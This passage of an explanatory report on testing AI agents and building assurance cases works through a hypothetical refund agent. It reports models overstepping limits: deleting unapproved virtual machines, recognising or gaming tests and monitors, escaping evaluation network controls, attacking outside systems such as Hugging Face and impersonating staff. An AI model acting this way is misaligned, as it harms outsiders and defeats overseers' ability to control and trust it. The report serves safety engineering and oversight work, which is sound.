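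Published safety scores may come from a setting that the buyer does not use. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capabilities at the highest. If the refund agent runs at a high setting, those safety scores come from a different configuration. Published scores can also be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

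Simulating real traffic can reveal problems that a test author would not think of. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, includes cases from a simulation of the company's internal use. In one, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, ended the programs running on them and removed working files.

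The refund company can run a similar test by giving last month's messages to a new version of the agent and connecting it to a test copy of the payment service. However, the recorded messages contain no replies to questions the old agent never asked, so the simulation becomes less realistic once the new agent responds differently.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026, engineers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. AISI reports that, despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

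It is hard to measure how often models recognise tests, because evaluators often have to rely on what the model writes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. If a model never mentions a test without recognising one, then:

*share of runs that mention the test = share in which the model recognises it × share of those in which it mentions it*

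A model that mentions being tested in 16% of tests might recognise only those tests, or it might recognise 80% of tests and mention this in only a fifth of them. Apollo therefore warned that the lower rate was not clearly an improvement.

OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, a refund agent might keep its payments small after reasoning that the monitor probably checks only large ones. A more realistic test would not remove this problem, because the agent has a monitor in real use too.

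Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during an AISI test. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of failure even when the model has written that nothing is real.

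Anthropic investigated a separate incident with the same model by restarting it at chosen points and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to judge them real. This suggests that working on the task had biased how the model interpreted the evidence.

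In a replication of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated. It was in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. Newer models do not always do better. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

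The refund company can check for such effects by running the same cases twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User 14", and once with realistic names and histories. If the results differ, the agent responds to those signs. If they match, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests, so the company still needs evidence from real payments.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

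The AISI incident began as a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, 19 in total by AISI's count. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

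| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are not failure rates. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used things that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The other five models had no failures in their 44 combined runs, but this is also weak evidence. Even if those runs had been independent and the models identical, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate would be 6.6%.

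The test set-up was itself a system with several parts.

| Part | State during the test |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Set the challenge but did not specifically forbid using the internet against outsiders; errors in some runs made the challenge seem impossible by permitted means |
| Network permission | Open internet access, granted on purpose so that agents could download tools |
| Filter | The developers' cyber classifiers, switched off to measure the models' full ability |
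| Sandbox | Isolated the agents from AISI's other systems |
| Monitor | General security monitoring, with nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran |
| Stop control | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert |

As AISI intended, the agents could download their tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. But the sandbox protected only AISI's own systems, and the filters that might have protected outsiders were off. Outsiders' safety therefore depended on their own caution and the models' restraint. AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

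The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because in some runs an agent went beyond its task even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The evaluation starts, and the unsanctioned activity begins the same day |
| 28 July, morning | Security monitoring flags unusual data leaving a test system, and staff begin to review it within minutes |
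| 28 July, within an hour of the alert | AISI ends all runs and isolates the machines |
| 3 August | AISI informs OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report |

Of the time needed for a stop, detection took about three days and all the later steps took an hour at most. Monitoring the agents' internet traffic could therefore have saved days, far more than the minutes a faster stop control would have saved. The evaluation's start date and the date of the notice come from OpenAI, and the publication date comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

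AISI tested configurations that are not commercially available, so the incident does not show how often a product with its safeguards on would do the same, or that the missing safeguards would have worked. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. However, some organisations also use Mythos 5 without the classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to them by invitation, for defensive work.

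### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July 2026. They had also removed product safeguards to measure what their models could do.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Granted on purpose | Restricted, but agents got past the controls | Left open by mistake |
| Time from first unauthorised activity to discovery | About 3 days | 11 days | About seven months in the longest case |
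| Means of discovery | General security monitoring | Detection of suspicious internal activity | Search of old transcripts |

At OpenAI, earlier warnings had not led to a lasting fix. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cyber evaluation. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It took the service offline, blocked the weakness the agents had used and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

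The next day, agents began to reach the internet through a different, previously unknown weakness in that kind of service. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containment on 20 July. The first repair had closed the known route, but whether agents had another way out depended on the whole environment. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

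Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, including one containing the fourth incident, from January 2026. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

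Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted behaviour this severe. None of them included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. This is encouraging, but a check against past behaviour may not show what an agent would try after being blocked. A third monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The refund company's monitor should therefore check payments directly instead of relying on the agent's explanation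 of them.

### Safer test environments

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

- It tightened control of internet access. Staff now have to justify granting access, which had been the default in cyber tests.
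- It introduced monitoring that watches evaluations as they run. The aim is to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. Its plans included checks that each task has a solution by the intended route.

AISI (2026) now states that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same reasoning favours an enforced stop over a cooperative one.

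OpenAI moved its frontier training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of those environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these attacks found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger defences, but the attacks do not show how many weaknesses remain.

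OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had not covered every workload that used tools, as Virtualization Review (2026) reports. It now halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. The refund company could adopt the same rule with a much shorter limit, because at 40 wrong payments a minute, a 30-minute wait would allow 1,200 of them, worth up to $600,000.

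The Australian government published the guidance *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises them to limit permissions, issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, test the emergency shutdown, and avoid relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers higher-risk cyber testing and excludes production systems, so following it would not show that an agent is safe in everyday use.

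Similar incidents continued after the first repairs. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents accessed no private data.

The refund company's own tests need similar protection. To test an enforced stop, an engineer runs an agent that keeps trying to pay. If the test copy of the payment service has a forgotten connection to the real one, the test can send real refunds to customers. The engineer should therefore confirm that the test has no way to move real money before switching off any safeguard.

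### Changes that make a result out of date

AISI's incident also shows how a sound decision can become outdated. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Few of the papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped focused mainly on this problem.

Models can change faster than a company can test them. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*, 2026). The new version scored 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and used about 10% to 30% more output tokens, the units of text a model produces. The 2,995 stop trials that would support the refund company's claim take about ten days on one installation, so if the company had started them the day GPT-6 Sol appeared,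 GPT-6.1 Sol would have replaced it before they finished.

A model's name may not identify the exact version. OpenAI notes that it continually revises its models, and that its scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and so may differ slightly from published values. A company therefore needs to record the exact snapshot it tested and, if the supplier allows, keep using it until a newer one has passed the tests.

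The system can also change while the model stays the same. A new sentence in the instructions can make the agent more generous, and a new voucher tool creates a route to customers' money that the old stop tests never covered. Wider permissions let through mistaken payments that the software used to block. Memory is harder to track because it changes without a release. If the agent stores the note "this customer's claims are always genuine", it may treat the next claim differently even though no version number has changed. A tester can check for this by running the same cases with an empty memory and with copies of memories from several months of use.

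A new group of users can also invalidate a result. OpenAI first included dedicated tests for users under 18 in the August update of GPT-5.6, because it applies specific safety standards to teenagers. If the refund company opens in Germany, its old test results do not cover German messages or a thousand written as "1.000".

Test results can go out of date even when the system stays the same, because the outside world changes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports AISI's finding that two OpenAI models could break into a hardened simulated company network without human help, although its designers had planted no route for an attack. After this finding, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations in December 2026 to revisit their risk assessments. A fraud filter that withstood skilled attackers last year may not withstand people who use such models.

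### Staged release and evidence from use

A staged release limits the damage if test results do not hold. The refund company could start in shadow mode, in which the agent proposes refunds while staff decide and pay. Next, the agent might handle 5% of customers by itself, with a limit of $50 per refund. The company would raise the share and the limit only after each stage met a standard set in advance.

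If the agent makes 50 payments a day in the second stage, it reaches 3,000 in 60 days, and the company can lose at most $150,000. If none of those payments is wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%. This result applies only to refunds of up to $50 and to the kinds of customers in that stage. If staff choose the easiest cases for the stage, the result is weak evidence about the rest, so the company should choose customers at random.

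The calculation also assumes that someone notices every wrong payment. Customers who are underpaid will complain, but those who are overpaid may not. The company therefore needs to check a random sample of payments afterwards. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, a careful review of 600 has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Runtime monitoring can also detect when operating conditions no longer match those of the test. The company's claim about the stop control covers up to 200 open requests. Above that number, software can hold new requests or lower the payment limit until the queue shrinks. Similar checks can detect an unfamiliar language, a changed tool description or an unusual share of rejected payments. The monitor needs testing too, and outside researchers have begun to audit such monitoring at AI companies.

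### How often to repeat a stop drill

A stop control can break without anyone noticing, for example because an administrator changes a permission. Nobody learns of the fault until the next drill or the next emergency. If such faults occur at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, and drills take place every *T* years, then the control is broken for roughly this share of the time:

*λ × T / 2*

The formula divides by two because, on average, a fault occurs halfway between two drills. It assumes that faults are rare, that each drill reveals any fault, and that engineers repair it at once.

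Suppose the control breaks once every two years. With monthly drills, it would be out of order about 2% of the time, or 20 times the company's claimed failure rate. To reach one in 1,000, the company would have to hold a drill every day and a half. Only an automatic test would be practical that often. It could use the same controls to stop a spare copy of the agent each night.

Drills with the supervisor can be less frequent than automatic tests, but they should start without warning, at busy times and at night. An automatic test cannot show whether the night supervisor's account still works or whether the supervisor knows which screen to open.

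### Change plans agreed in advance

One option is to agree in advance which changes to a system are allowed and which test results the changed system must achieve. Rerunning every test after every change would make updates very slow, and choosing tests case by case would make it easy to skip inconvenient ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such plans for medical devices and calls them *predetermined change control plans*. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices with AI functions in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example,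 the plan for software that reads medical scans might allow retraining for a new type of scanner if accuracy stays above a stated level.

No regulator has to approve the refund agent's updates, but the company can agree on a similar plan with its risk managers.

| Change | Tests to repeat before full release |
|---|---|
| New model or snapshot | Refund and fraud cases on the assembled agent; cooperative stop; attempts to split payments; a short check of the enforced stop |
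| New instructions | Refund and fraud cases; cooperative stop; cases that the old instructions handled badly |
| New tool or tool description | Search for new routes to money; enforced stop on every route; payment limits, including currencies and units |
| Wider permission or higher limit | Replay of previously blocked proposals; enforced stop; new calculation of the largest possible loss |
| New memory design, or a large growth in stored memory | The same cases with empty and accumulated memories; recovery after a restart |
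| New country, language or user group | Refund and fraud cases from that group; number formats; planted bad refunds for the approvers |
| More than 200 open requests | Full stop test at the new load; time from alarm to decision |
| New approvers or a new approval screen | Planted good and bad refunds; a stop drill by the people on duty |
| New methods of fraud | Attack tests on the filters, separately and together |

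An enforced stop does not rely on the model, so it needs only a short check after the model changes. This is another reason to build important controls from conventional software, whose test results can stay valid across several models.

The company also has to decide how large a decline each test should be able to detect. Suppose the old version makes mistakes in 1% of cases and the new one in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,300 cases for each version. A check of 100 cases would often miss this doubling of the error rate.

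This kind of plan works best when the company knows what will change. A medical manufacturer may retrain its own model, but the refund company rents one and cannot describe its supplier's next version. The refund company can still set the tests and pass marks before that version arrives, and keep the old version to return to if the new one fails. If several changes arrive together, the company should test the combination, because separate tests of a new model and a new tool may not reveal how the model will use the tool.

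## How is the evidence assembled into an argument for the whole system?

The refund company now has results from payment tool tests and timed stop trials, its approvers' detection rates, and a list of what to retest after each change. Someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough to let the agent pay real customers. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can challenge it.

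*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a reactor fire at Windscale. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after fatal accidents. Regulators in these industries set goals, and the company that builds or runs the system has to argue that it meets them.

### A case for stopping the refund agent

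The writers of an assurance case start with a top claim and divide it into smaller and smaller sub-claims until evidence can confirm each one directly. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that they must also explain each division. This explanation, called the argument, gives the reasons why the top claim must be true if the sub-claims are. The writers should also list their assumptions.

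The refund company might make this top claim: *In the listed configuration, with up to 200 open requests, we can stop the agent before it pays out more than $20,000 in wrong refunds that no human approved.* In this version, the monitor suspends payments by itself.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size: the payment tool pays at most $500 without a human's approval | Orders just below and above the limit, with and without approval | Component test |
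| Rate: the payment service carries out at most 40 of the agent's orders in any minute | A script that floods the service with orders | Component test |
| Routes: the agent has no other way to send money | A search of its tools and permissions, and attempts to pay by every route | Assembled system |
| Detection: the monitor suspends payments within 30 seconds of the first wrong one | Faults injected during complete runs | Assembled system |
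| Cut-off: no payment goes out more than 30 seconds after the monitor acts | Timed stop trials with a full queue, a slow payment service and lost connections | Assembled system |

The argument is the loss calculation from the stop tests. Detection and cut-off take at most one minute, so at 40 payments a minute and $500 a payment, the loss is at most $20,000.

Component tests are enough for the size and rate limits because two conventional programs enforce them whatever the agent does. The cut-off time depends on how the monitor, the permissions and the queue work together, so testing one part alone can't establish it. The search for other routes also has to cover the assembled system.

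The company also assumes that its test copy of the payment service delays orders the same way the real one does, and that the versions in use are the ones it tested. Refunds above $500 need a separate case, which would depend on how many bad requests the approvers catch. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe without qualification from claims that hold only under stated constraints. The refund claim is the second type, so it no longer holds when the queue exceeds 200 requests.

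### Where AI assurance may go wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have compared AI assurance with the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they warn that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. Much of their analysis concerns what the system is, how good it must be and how far anyone should trust it.

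Companies often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because software can be dangerous only as part of a particular aircraft doing a particular job. If the safety case for a refund system covered only the language model, it would leave out the payment queue, the night supervisor and the service that delivers updates. Drawing the boundary is harder for the maker of a general-purpose model, who doesn't know what systems customers will build.

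How good a system must be is partly a social question. People tolerate more deaths on the roads than in the air, and a small harm can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. The required standard also determines how engineers must work. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that putting more effort into everyday software development won't achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because such systems need different methods of design and justification.

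They also report that no modern aircraft accident has happened because a system was not built to its specification. They trace all the system failures behind these accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. If AI systems follow the same pattern, the refund company should worry more about a missing row in its table than about a badly tested one.

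Trust involves judging both how safe the system is and how confident the assessor can be of that. Doubts about sub-claims can add up. If the company is 95% confident of each of its five sub-claims, its confidence in the top claim may be as low as 75% (100% − 5 × 5%). To ensure at least 95% confidence in the top claim, it needs 99% confidence in each sub-claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, the usual AI tests, such as random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, provide very low confidence because no theory connects what testers measure with what users need to know. For example, if a monitor caught 20 injected faults, the company needs a reason to believe that real faults resemble the injected ones before it can conclude that the monitor will catch the next real fault.

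### Guarding the AI with simpler parts

When engineers can't give strong assurance for a component, they can put a guard around it. A guard is a separate, well-understood part that checks what the component does and blocks anything outside safe limits. Building one doesn't require understanding how the component works. For example, operators protect a nuclear reactor by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without a detailed model of every process in the core.

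Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. For example, the best answer to the fear that a power reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb is that its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is far more convincing than a calculation that the material is unlikely to come together.

The refund company can use this idea by having the agent pay from a separate account that has no overdraft and never holds more than $20,000. Even if the monitor and the stop control both fail, the agent can't pay out more than that before someone refills the account. This claim depends on the bank's rules rather than five sub-claims about timing and behaviour, though it still assumes the agent has no other source of money.

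Guards become harder to build as AI does more of the work. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a range of systems. A self-driving car is at one end, with AI that recognises objects and plenty of traditional engineering around it. A general language model with instructions and some tools is at the other end, and it might do any job a person does at a computer.

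In systems of the latter kind, people often can't specify a correct output in advance, although they recognise one when they see it. The refund agent's emails have this problem. A program can check that an email contains no account numbers, but not that it describes the refund policy honestly. Another language model could read each email, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want AI checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. Some AI work is still easy to check, because verifying an answer can be much easier than finding it. For instance, a staff timetable may take hours to construct, but a short program can find any clash in it.

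Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and conclude that developers should stop trying and concentrate on using AI safely. They argue for this in a two-page paper but don't test it. The refund example supports only part of their conclusion. The separate account limits the loss, but a company whose agent wasted up to $20,000 between refills would soon switch it off. The company needs a model that usually judges refund claims correctly, as well as a guard against its mistakes.

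### Attacking one step of the case

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method for writing assurance cases. Writers may use only five kinds of step, and the refund case contains all of them:

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim exact, as when "stopped in time" becomes "before $20,000 in wrong refunds".
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as size, rate, routes, detection and cut-off.
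- *Calculation* derives a value from other values, here the maximum loss.
- *Substitution* replaces one claim with another, such as a claim about real faults with one about injected faults.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a test result.

The sub-claims must normally guarantee the claim above them. The case is finished only when its writers can't think of any new information that would change their judgement.

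To reach that standard, writers and reviewers look for defeaters, specific reasons a claim or step may be false. Anyone can attach one to any part of the case. The writers must then refute it with further argument and evidence, change the case or the system, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They keep refuted defeaters on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

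Suppose a reviewer challenges the detection step with the defeater that the monitor detects a sudden burst of wrong payments but misses a fault that makes only one payment in 50 wrong. At 1,000 payments a day, that fault causes 20 wrong payments worth up to $10,000 in total each day, so the loss can reach $20,000 in two days. The separate account doesn't prevent this loss, because staff keep refilling it while everything looks normal.

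The company replies that the monitor caught all 20 injected faults within 30 seconds. But each of those faults produced a burst. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to ask how much a piece of evidence increases their belief in a claim, and whether it supports the opposite claim equally well. A monitor that misses slow faults would also have caught all 20 bursts, so the result is not evidence against the defeater. When the company then injects a slow fault, the monitor raises no alarm for a week, so the company has not refuted the defeater.

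The company could now restrict its top claim to sudden faults, which would be honest but leave it exposed to slow ones. Alternatively, it could change the system so that software holds a random 16% of payments until a person has checked them, and suspends the agent when that person finds a wrong one. If the checker recognises every wrong payment, the chance that 40 in a row escape the sample is:

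*(1 − 0.16)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009*

That is just under one in 1,000, and it holds however slowly the wrong payments arrive. This repair introduces a new defeater, because checkers overlook things. If they recognise only half of the wrong payments they check, the company has to hold 32% of all payments to get the same result. The company must either accept the risk of frauds that no checker can recognise or reduce it by other means.

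### From a component case to a system case

The University of York has published guidance for separate levels of the argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers machine-learned components. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, a journal article by Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), presents it to engineers. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), covers the complete system. The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument of Habli and colleagues joins AMLAS and SACE and adds further layers.

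| | AMLAS | SACE | BIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A component trained for a specific purpose | One autonomous system, up to its release | The whole argument, including ethics and general-purpose models |
| Main claim | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it | The system is sufficiently safe inside and outside its defined operating context | Using the system is ethically acceptable, with safety as one part of that |
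| Typical evidence | Quality of the data; performance and robustness tests | Hazard analysis, design reviews, and tests of subsystems and the system | All of this, plus evaluations of general-purpose models and reasons for trade-offs |

Requirements link evidence about components to the argument for the whole system. SACE derives safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system, then passes them down level by level to the parts. At each level, engineers must show that each requirement is met, using evidence from that level, the level below, or both. They must also show that they have managed any new hazards the design creates. When a requirement reaches a machine-learned component, engineers apply AMLAS and use the results as evidence at the levels above.

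Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To reduce it, the system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, alert the services within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the fires that its instrument captures. Engineers can test the 95% requirement by running the network on recorded images. They can't test the three-hour limit that way, because the delay also depends on when the satellite passes over and how fast the ground station forwards the alert. The 95% requirement also excludes fires that the instrument never captures, so the network can meet it while the services miss many fires.

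SACE also requires an argument for what happens outside the operating context. For the refund agent, this means showing what the system does with the 201st open request or a message in an untested language. But SACE covers only activities up to release, and it does not explicitly address systems that work together. The company would need other methods to handle its email and chat agents both refunding the same case.

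AMLAS is meant for components with a specific purpose, so it fits a wildfire detector better than a rented language model. BIG therefore has a separate module for general-purpose models, which the refund company could fill with its supplier's evaluations. The company would still have to argue that the model judges refunds well and that the whole system is safe. The ethical layer covers who bears the remaining risk. For example, a company can reduce its own losses by refusing more refunds, but honest customers then lose money they are owed. Habli and colleagues offer BIG as a template with examples, and do not test whether people who use it make better decisions.

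### Passing evidence along by machine

A written case goes out of date whenever someone updates a component. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes using software to keep the case current. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record that states the property tested, how testers measured it, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the result holds. The record also contains a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested, so a result for one version can't pass as a result for another.

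Rules then calculate new records when components change or combine. In Zhao's example, a chatbot has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and engineers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software calculates a new accuracy of 92%:

*(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92*

After release, a monitor detects that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. This exceeds the 3% limit for alerting the engineers and the 4% limit for restoring the previous version, so the software does both.

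The combined records are reliable only if the rules for combining them are sound. The 92% is correct for the collection of documents, but the chatbot's answers may be much less accurate if most customers ask about topics in the new documents. Zhao also suggests that when two models vote, the pair should be given the lower of their scores for withstanding attacks, such as 60% when the models score 80% and 60%. Zhao calls this conservative, but the pair may score only 40% if it answers correctly only when both models do and they fail on different inputs. Zhao's chatbot only illustrates the method, so it isn't evidence that such rules predict how real systems behave.

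Locherer and colleagues make the more modest proposal of attaching an indicator to each important claim to show when the claim no longer holds. For a system that detects people near a machine, the indicator might be five missed detections in a row. In the refund case, the indicator for the detection step could be any wrong payment that staff find before the monitor does. One such payment would not prove the $20,000 claim false, but it would lead the company to re-examine that step. Locherer and colleagues want assessors to use such arguments when certifying AI safety components under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and Machinery Regulation, because assessors still lack an accepted procedure for AI.

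### VITAL in drug development

In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) at AstraZeneca, IQVIA, NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine, worked out how an industry might apply these ideas to agents. They drew on 113 publications and interviews with 18 specialists. Users of their framework describe the agent's purpose and risk, set up basic controls, test its behaviour and document the results.

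Burugupalli and colleagues evaluate an agent's whole trajectory as well as its final answer. Suppose an agent recommends hospitals for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another retrieves each hospital's past results correctly, but the handover between them omits the hospitals' current capacity. The final ranking looks plausible but is misleading. A human who sees only the ranking can't spot the omission, so Burugupalli and colleagues would also test whether reviewers have the information, authority and time to prevent harm.

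Their rule for reusing evidence would help any company that relies on a supplier's tests. An earlier result counts only if its configuration, data, tool permissions, workflow limits and pass criteria are close enough to those of the system being validated. Under this rule, the refund company could rarely use a chat benchmark as evidence about payments.

The amount of evidence depends on a risk score:

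*risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact*

Autonomy scores run from 1 for a system that retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own behaviour. The other factors start at 1 and rise when actions are hard to undo, reasoning is hard to inspect, or patients could suffer. The table shows the scores for four uses and how they change when the factors rise less steeply.

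| Use | Original score | Score with smaller factors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9 (moderate) | 6.1 (moderate) |
| Analysing diseases and treatments | 10.0 (high) | 8.8 (moderate) |
| Correcting slow enrolment | 11.7 (high) | 8.0 (moderate) |
| Comparing trial designs | 30.4 (very high) | 17.6 (high) |

Three of the four uses drop one risk category, so the framework requires less evidence for them, even though the agents have not changed. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers for illustration. Only two of the four applications were existing systems, both at AstraZeneca. The researchers plan a 12- to 18-month study of whether different assessors reach the same risk category and how many known faults the tests detect.

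### Safety cases for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also adopted the term "safety case". Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that AISI made them a research programme in 2024. Researchers have since published outlines of safety cases, which differ in how much of the system their claims cover.

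An *inability argument* is an argument that an AI can't do a certain dangerous thing, such as carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The evidence comes mainly from tests of the model. If true, the conclusion holds for many systems built on that model, as long as the testers gave the model tools at least as good as its users will. A *control argument* is an argument that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Because this argument is about the whole system, it needs evidence that the monitors, permissions, staff and stop controls work together. A reader can sort the claims in a developer's risk report by asking whether each one would still hold if someone removed the monitor or gave the model a new tool.

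Feakins and colleagues have many criticisms of this work. In one outline, the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. Many outlines also focus on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft engine's safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on passing its final tests. They want safety cases to begin before training and continue until the system goes out of service.

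This comparison is stronger for some parts of an AI system than for others. Engineers can explain how a change to a permission or a stop control makes the system safer, but they can seldom work out a model's behaviour from decisions about its training. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about an engine, and developers have to rely more on tests. Habli also helped to write SACE and BIG, and so has a stake in the tradition that the paper defends.

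### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

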